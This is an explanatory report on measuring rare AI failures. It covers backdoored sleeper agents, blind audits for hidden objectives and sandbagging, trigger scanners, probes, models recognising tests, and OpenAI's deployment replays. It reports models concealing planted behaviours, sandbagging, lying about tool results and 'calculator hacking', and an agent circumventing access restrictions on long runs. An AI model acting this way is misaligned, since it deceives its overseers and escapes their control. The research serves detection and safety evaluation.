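Planted faults can show how often testers find learnable triggers. In an early experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved helpfully until they saw a particular detail, such as the current year, and then turned harmful. The models passed standard safety evaluations, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). Several safety training methods also failed to remove the behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, specialised training method that made backdoors easier to remove from the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

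Unlike Hubinger's team, testers in a blind audit don't know what has been planted in the model. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited this model found the hidden objective.

That exercise had no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it couldn't show how often a team would raise a false alarm. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included some in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or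 switching languages.

A blue team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

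The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their transcripts looked like those of a model that really was weaker. Training the sandbaggers on a single correct answer from the test restored their full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial round. Planted sandbagging may also be harder to find than accidental sandbagging. A model that underperforms as a result of its own reasoning might reveal this in what it writes, whereas these models were trained directly to underperform and didn't need to reason about it.

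AuditBench has many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to it. Some of the behaviours appear in almost any conversation, such as flattery. Others have a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. These are the success rates for some of the tools:

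| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and have a second AI write many possible openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and have the model write the user's side of many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

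The three best tools all work from outside the model. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The investigator often misread the tools' output or followed false leads. The honesty adjustment, for instance, made models confess to faults they didn't have.

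Having the model write the user's messages worked especially well for finding the behaviour triggered by Anthropic's researchers. The investigator rarely discovered this behaviour through chat alone. When the model wrote the user's messages, its invented users said they worked at Anthropic, because it was reproducing the sort of conversation it had been trained on. The investigator followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An accidental fault like the refund agent's may leave no such clue, because nobody wrote training conversations to demonstrate it.

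These success rates probably overstate how well auditing would work on an unknown model. One correct guess out of ten counted as a success, and every model had a behaviour to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow extra training can leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually.

Some searches may instead have failed because there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with an unmodified Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. AuditBench's main results may not have the same problem, because they come from the larger Llama model. Still, anyone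 who plants faults to measure a search should first confirm that the faults work.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Microsoft's scanner relies on three signs that a model has been poisoned. Poisoned models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them when prompted with the special markers that normally structure a chat. Their attention mechanism processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. They also often respond to only part of the trigger. The scanner collects the leaked fragments, scores them for these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

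*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%, with a lower 95% bound of about 76%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

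If one in ten downloaded models had a backdoor of this kind, a clean scan at these rates would reduce the probability of a backdoor in a particular model from 10% to about 1.3%. That is useful for a company that downloads an open model, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and may miss other types. Microsoft tested it on models with at most 14 billion parameters. The refund company could not expect the scanner to find Fault B, which has no poisoning data to leak and leads to a different conversation each time.

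The tendency to respond to part of a trigger helps testers, because more inputs can set off the backdoor. But it may not extend to inputs that resemble the trigger only in meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search of a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester could still learn from such a list what subject to try next.

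Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a way to look for a trigger without running the model. The method calculates a statistic from the weights and picks the word, or piece of a word, most likely to belong to the trigger. Khilar settled on the rule for making this choice before building the test cases, and it was right for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat this kind of rule. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each model's weights, but something else scored higher overall, so the rule picked the wrong word.

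Both of those language models are small by current standards, and the TrojAI programme found that methods based on weights become much less effective as models grow. Its most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which works backwards from a bad output to an input that causes it, but this takes far more computing. Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

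### What a probe adds

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes an input. It might learn to recognise the state the model enters when a trigger is present. It could then flag the trigger even in a conversation where the model behaves well, whereas a black-box tester learns about a trigger only when the model visibly misbehaves.

Srivastava describes a probe by two numbers: α₁, the share of triggered inputs that it flags, and α₀, the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly leaves alone. He combines them into a measure of quality, γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. If the probe flags a fraction q of live conversations, the estimated share that contain the trigger is

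p = (q − (1 − α₀))/γ.

This subtracts the expected false alarms and then corrects for the triggers that the probe misses. To estimate the live failure rate to within an error ε_R, with a chance η of doing worse, Srivastava calculates that

18/(γ²ε_R²) × log(12/η)

samples are enough. The trigger's rarity in tests, ε, does not appear in this formula.

The samples have to include live conversations, because a probe can only count triggers in the conversations it reads. On the company's test mix, even a perfect probe would find a trigger in only 1 of every 100,000 conversations, although the share in live use is 200 times as high. The company could use the probe on recorded messages from real customers, as long as those resemble the messages the agent will receive.

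Rare triggers also require a much larger sample than it might seem. Suppose the probe is 99% accurate on both triggered and ordinary inputs, and the company wants to estimate its monthly failures to within 500, with 95% confidence. The formula gives a required sample of about 410 million conversations. A company that could judge the outcomes of live conversations could measure Fault B just as precisely by counting failures in only about 15,000 of them.

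Srivastava's formulas for the failure rates with and without the trigger are also wrong, because they leave out how many conversations the probe flagged and how many it didn't. For Fault B and the 99% probe, they would give an overall estimate of about minus 670 bad refunds a month, however much data the company had. Weighting the two groups by their sizes corrects the error, and the formula for p is unaffected.

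False alarms are a more lasting problem. In 10,000 live conversations, about 20 contain Fault B's trigger. The 99% probe would flag nearly all of those and about 100 ordinary conversations as well. The company can subtract the false alarms if it knows their rate very precisely. But if it assumes a rate of 1% when the true rate is 1.2%, it would conclude that an agent without the fault had triggers in 1 in 490 conversations, almost exactly the true share of 1 in 500 for Fault B. In the sandbagging exercise, double negatives set off false alarms, so a rate measured on one set of conversations may not hold for another.

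Published accuracy figures can hide this difficulty. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated prompts with planted triggers from other prompts, achieving a nearly perfect F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms. F1 depends on how common triggers are in the test set. The 99% probe would score 0.99 if half of the prompts contained the trigger, but only 0.28 if 1 in 500 did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a triggered input higher than an ordinary one. It doesn't depend on how common triggers are, so it doesn't show how many alarms would be false in live use.

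A probe with many false alarms can still save a lot of reading. The company would check about 120 flagged conversations instead of 10,000, and about 10 of the 120 would contain a forbidden refund. In the original test, though, the probe would have flagged about 100 conversations, and there is a 90% chance none would have contained the trigger.

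## Tests that the system recognises, and replays of real conversations

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on that knowledge. If a model behaves worse when it sees no sign of a test, the absence of such signs is the trigger, and a test that the model recognises cannot include that trigger.

Suppose a second refund agent follows the rules whenever it recognises a test, but gives a forbidden refund in 1 of every 500 other conversations. If it recognises 99% of the company's 10,000 test conversations, only about 100 of them show how it treats customers, and there is an 82% chance that all 100 are clean. A hundred clean conversations support a ceiling on the failure rate of about 1 in 34, but the company would probably report 1 in 3,339 because it doesn't know which conversations the agent recognised. If the agent recognises every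 test conversation written this way, another million of them will also be clean.

Real models may not behave like this. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the test without changing its answer. Researchers have measured recognition, mentions and changes in behaviour separately, and one often predicts another poorly.

### How well models recognise tests

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents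 at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

EvalDetectBench is an updated version of this experiment, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models acted as judges. Each judge answered up to five either-or questions about a transcript, such as whether a requester or an evaluator benefits most from it, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had their company's highest AUROC. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, even a judge with an AUROC of 0.89 would rank the real one as more test-like about one time in nine.

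These scores measure how well a model recognises a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how well it does so unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one by itself. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which neither Li's team nor earlier researchers have tested.

Much of models' ability to recognise tests seems to depend on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 37 open models, and the best scored 0.714 on chat transcripts. They then used prompts in which real requests were as likely as test questions to be laid out like a benchmark. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Replacing exam-style questions with ordinary messages may therefore make a test much harder for a model to recognise.

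It is less clear whether this also removes the signs of recognition inside the model. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on the original prompts and then reworded the prompts. One model's accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probes still separated tests from real use with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that its probes responded overwhelmingly to benchmark layouts and failed on free-form prompts. A probe that works on one set of rewordings may therefore still be detecting layout.

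### Recognition without a remark

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can search this reasoning for remarks about being tested. During one assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me". Fortune (2025) reports that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment of that model, especially when the scenarios were strange.

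A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of remarks is weak evidence that it hasn't. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, gives AISI's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. A tester who counted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

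*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six open models' remarks about being tested with their internal activity. Probes of that activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model recognised the test, and the probe scores barely predicted which responses would contain one, with a correlation of at most 0.19. The correlation was weak partly because all the prompts in this comparison came from the same test and very few responses contained such a remark.

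Counting a model's remarks about being tested can still help to identify unrealistic tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model makes such remarks in safety evaluations and in live use. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Beam's developers would have good reason to distrust that test in particular, although they acknowledge that a low rate elsewhere is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

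An outside evaluator gave no verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend. Heidari and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card, report that the evaluator declined because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* names the evaluator as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and criticises Anthropic for treating the episode as a footnote.

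AISI's 2.3% and Apollo's experience concern the same model, so how often it makes such remarks must depend heavily on the test. Apollo's decision was defensible, because a clean result would have been equally likely from a model that behaves well everywhere and from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But it also removed an independent check at a time when such checks were brief. AISI had three working days with an early version of the model, according to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a detailed review of the system card.

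### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by altering that recognition. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi quotes the company's finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperating with harmful instructions and helping with misuse. Other tests showed limited effects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which similar changes to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful actions more likely in some scenarios designed to elicit them.

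These results suggest that ordinary tests make the models look somewhat safer than they are. Zvi's review also gives a less worrying explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a malicious request. If so, the same suspicion would help it recognise such requests in live use, and suppressing that suspicion would make the model look less safe than it is.

According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) added statements about being tested to the written reasoning of open models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. The same paper cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which similar edits did change how often models took covert actions. The effect may depend on the behaviour being tested, since whether anyone is watching matters more when the action is covert.

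If Knecht and colleagues' result also holds for Claude, Apollo's transcripts may have been more informative than it feared. But a model can still recognise a test after its remark about the test is deleted. In Anthropic's experiment, the intervention reduced such remarks but had little effect on unspoken recognition. Finding that editing the remarks has a small effect is therefore weak evidence that recognition is harmless.

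Other work also suggests that many models do not change their behaviour much. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on what they believed about being observed.

Nayan and colleagues told 35 open models what kind of situation they were in. With no added statement, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. If these models simply behaved better under test, the claim that the situation was real should have raised compliance. In one model, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points. These figures don't measure the effect of recognising a test unprompted, because the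 models were told about the grader.

The study also compared six measures across the models, including recognition, internal signals and sensitivity to such statements. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less affected by how the request was presented (a correlation of −0.79). With about 35 models, the study could easily have missed correlations weaker than about 0.3. Still, the results don't support using a recognition score to predict how much a model's behaviour will change.

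The refund company therefore can't use an AUROC to correct its failure rate. A high score means the rate may not hold in live use, but it doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower, or by how much. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is building more tests from real internal transcripts. It also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release.

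### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real use. In deployment simulation, a developer replays past conversations with a model it has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
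2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an AI auditor to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for the AI graders, count each kind of misbehaviour in the new replies, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecasts.

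The last step is unusual. Most safety tests never produce a number that anyone could later prove wrong.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products that use the models. The forecasts apply only to the kinds of conversation that remain.

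The replays were much harder to recognise than traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and labelled each one as a test or real use. It recognised 98.9 to 100% of traditional tests, which included maths competition questions and programming tasks. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Many of the traditional tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

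GPT-5.2's reasoning showed a similar pattern. It explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

This comparison may overstate how well the method works, because it replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript affected how test-like the transcript looked to every judge, and that regenerating up to nine messages at the end did not remove the effect. A new model might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. This matters less when both models come from the same company and write in a similar style.

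### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, and the team also made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the existing tests. The replays were right in every case that the existing tests got right, but 13 cases is a small sample.

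Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of those test prompts, so the tests couldn't rank the models, even though the real rates changed by factors of 2.5 to 18.

A company can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can't tell which of its forecasts belong to the group with 92% accuracy. Across all 27 comparable cases, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly 20 times and the existing tests 16 times.

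The replays also had to compete with a very cheap forecast, which was that every failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was slightly worse. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast from replays | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
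| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replays were useful for forecasting lying about tools, because the rate roughly tripled and a forecast based on the previous model's rate would have missed the increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had done a search. The replays predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

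For the nine rates that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, a forecast of no change was more accurate than the replays in six cases. For the 11 that changed more, the replays were more accurate in eight. A sensible company might therefore compare the two forecasts and investigate when they differ. This would have drawn attention to calculator hacking, although the replay predicted a change in the wrong direction.

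The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. It then improved the replay software and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real failure rates. Later it corrected errors in the figures for both comparison methods. The evidence that replays predicted failure rates better than the existing tests varied with each version. Chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable 13% of the time for the first set, 0.6% for the second and 4.7% after the corrections. No version was convincingly more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same.

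### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users have started asking for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release. They first used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The failure rates should have matched the real ones apart from chance, so any further difference came from the replay environment. They then compared those results with GPT-5.4's replies to older GPT-5.2 conversations to find the effect of using out-of-date ones.

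The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main reason was that the replays generated replies with different software from the live service, which it says it has since fixed.

A company can run a similar check before a release by testing its current model on replays of that model's own conversations. If the replays give 5 failures per 100,000 replies and real use gives 50, the company knows that something is missing from the test environment. The check can't reveal a problem that affects only the new model.

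Tools make an accurate replay harder. A web page used in the original conversation may have changed, or a file may no longer exist. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, OpenAI had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. It gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. When an AI judge saw a real session and a simulated one side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%. A stronger judge, or the model under test, might still notice differences that this judge missed.

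Even a perfect test environment would not produce one fixed failure rate for each model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that they typically varied more during a single model's time in use than they changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. Changes in OpenAI's instructions to its models and in what people ask may explain some of the weekly variation.

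If the refund company based its forecast on conversations from one quiet week in March, the forecast could be wrong in the weeks after Christmas, even with the same agent. The team spread its samples over a long period and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Seasonal businesses may get better forecasts from conversations in the same season a year earlier, provided the product hasn't changed much.

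### Misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

The graders can count only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has described to them. The separate audit is meant to find new kinds. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later showed that an audit of replays would have found it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was of a fairly common kind.

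After releasing GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The 3/n rule would put the rate of any one new kind below about 1 in 233,000, but the team claimed only that it was below about 1 in 35,000. The team assumed that the auditor would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The looser limit is more credible because an auditor can easily overlook a single odd reply, but it still depends on ten examples always being enough for the auditor to notice.

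Replays, like any random sample, can miss very rare failures. OpenAI says it can't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest stratified sampling for such cases, but that wouldn't help if the failure depends on an ability that nobody had tried to use because the old model lacked it.

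### Replays by outsiders

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to share them. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

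The averages hide large errors for misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at six kinds of such misbehaviour and found errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Most WildChat conversations are short, and two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages. WildChat would be a poor basis for testing the refund agent, which looks up orders and moves money.

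Outsiders also usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which can identify a statement as false even though the reply asserts it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For replies that concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

One of Sheahan and Carroll's results is more favourable to artificial tests. They ranked models from several companies by how often an AI judge found any problem in 10,000 WildChat replays. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Invented scenarios may be good enough for choosing between models. They caution that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary failings, such as poor judgement about what to refuse.

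### What replays would show the refund company

Suppose that the company already has an earlier agent in use and replays 10,000 of its conversations with the new one. OpenAI samples messages at random, but most messages in a refund conversation don't involve a decision about money. The company would learn more by starting each replay at the point where the agent has to approve or refuse a refund. It would also need a simulated payment system, so that no money moves. The chances of seeing each fault at least once would be:

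| Fault | Original test | 10,000 replays |
|---|---|---|
| A, intermittent | 39% | 39% |
| B, condition-dependent | 5% | more than 99.9% |
| C, delayed | 0 | 0 to 86%, depending on its cause |

Replays make no difference to Fault A unless the company runs many more of them: a million would show about 50 cases.

The method helps most with Fault B. About 20 of the 10,000 past conversations would involve both a gift card and a foreign currency, and about 10 of those would end in a forbidden refund. From those 10 failures, the company could make a rough forecast of 1,000 bad refunds a month, with a 95% range of about 480 to 1,840. However, the customer may never mention how they paid. If that information comes from the order database and the replay leaves it out, the replay won't trigger the fault and the test will find no failures. The same happens if the company began accepting gift cards only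 after it recorded the conversations.

Whether the company would see Fault C depends on what causes it. About 200 of the replays could start after step 200, with the new agent given the whole history. If a long history is enough to cause the fault, the company should expect about two failures and would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one. But the earlier agent wrote that history, and the new one adds only a single reply. If Fault C develops from the new agent's own small mistakes over 200 steps, the replays would miss it because the new agent never takes those steps.

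## Failures that appear late or after a change

A failure rate per conversation treats a ten-step conversation and a 300-step one as equal trials. To deal with Fault C, the company needs a measure that takes length into account. The hazard rate is the chance that a session fails at its next step, given that it hasn't failed so far. If h(t) is the hazard at step t, the chance that a session reaches step T without failing is

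(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

When the hazards are small, the chance of a failure by step T is close to their sum, written H(T).

### What a test stopped at step 50 can bound

Suppose all 10,000 test conversations lasted until the cut-off at step 50 and none failed. The usual calculation limits H(50) to 1 in 3,339, no matter how the hazard varies within those 50 steps. It puts no limit on the hazard at step 51 or later.

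To say anything about longer sessions, the company has to make an assumption about the hazard, and the simplest is that it stays constant. The test then counts as 500,000 trials of one step each, and the upper bound on the hazard is 3/500,000, or 1 in 167,000 per step. If every session that passes step 200 ends at step 300, each of these sessions has at most a 1 in 556 chance of failing. The company would expect no more than 36 bad refunds a month from its 20,000 long sessions, but Fault C causes 200.

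The assumption matters so much because the same overall risk can arrive early or late in a session. Each fault below makes 1% of 300-step sessions fail:

| Hazard over the 300 steps | Failures expected in the original test | Chance that the test finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 17 | less than 1 in 10 million |
| Rises in proportion to the step number | 2.8 | 6% |
| Rises with the square of the step number | 0.5 | 62% |
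| Zero up to step 200, then constant (Fault C) | 0 | 100% |

A clean test almost rules out the constant hazard and is fair evidence against the one that rises in proportion. It provides little evidence about the third fault and none about Fault C.

### How many long sessions would reveal Fault C

The sessions have to run past step 200, and how far they run affects how many are needed. The table gives the number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing Fault C at least once. The last column assumes that the hazard after step 200 grows in proportion to the number of extra steps, with the total risk by step 300 still 1%.

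| Test stops at step | Sessions needed, constant hazard after step 200 | Sessions needed, rising hazard after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 210 | about 3,000 | about 27,000 |
| 250 | about 600 | about 1,200 |
| 300 | 299 | 299 |

The 299 full-length sessions contain about 90,000 steps, less than a fifth of the 500,000 in the original test. The company could have found Fault C with a smaller test made of longer sessions, although later steps take more compute because the model has a longer history to process. It would have needed to construct the long sessions deliberately, because only 2% of live sessions pass step 200. A random sample would have needed about 15,000 conversations, each run to its natural end.

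The company could use fewer steps by running 30 sessions to step 200, saving them, and continuing each one ten times to step 300. That takes 36,000 steps and gives 300 endings. If the fault depends only on chance after step 200, these endings are as likely to reveal it as 300 separate sessions. But if it depends on what happened earlier, the ten endings of one session will tend to fail or pass together. The company then effectively has only about 30 trials and a 26% chance of seeing the fault.

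### Evidence that long sessions fail differently

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. By this account, the chance of failure at each message rises as the conversation continues, though OpenAI gave no rates.

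Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also claimed that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, which would still allow almost 1 in 20 to go wrong. In a later post, OpenAI still called it a "difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time.

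OpenAI encountered this problem again with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff monitored access to the model, then paused access after the model took unwanted actions that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. These actions included getting around restrictions on what it could reach.

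Long runs contributed to these failures in more than one way. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and in one case it found a way through after an hour. It was also worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Some sequences of actions led to an outcome that nobody would have approved, even though each step looked acceptable. A judge that assesses each step separately would miss such a failure even if the test were long enough.

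OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The account doesn't give the number of sessions before or after the pause, so an outsider can't calculate a hazard from it. OpenAI's advice that tests should match the length of real runs is still sound.

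The hazard does not always rise, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the hazard per hour of work were constant, doubling the length would square the chance of success, and 46% would become 21%, well below the estimated 35%.

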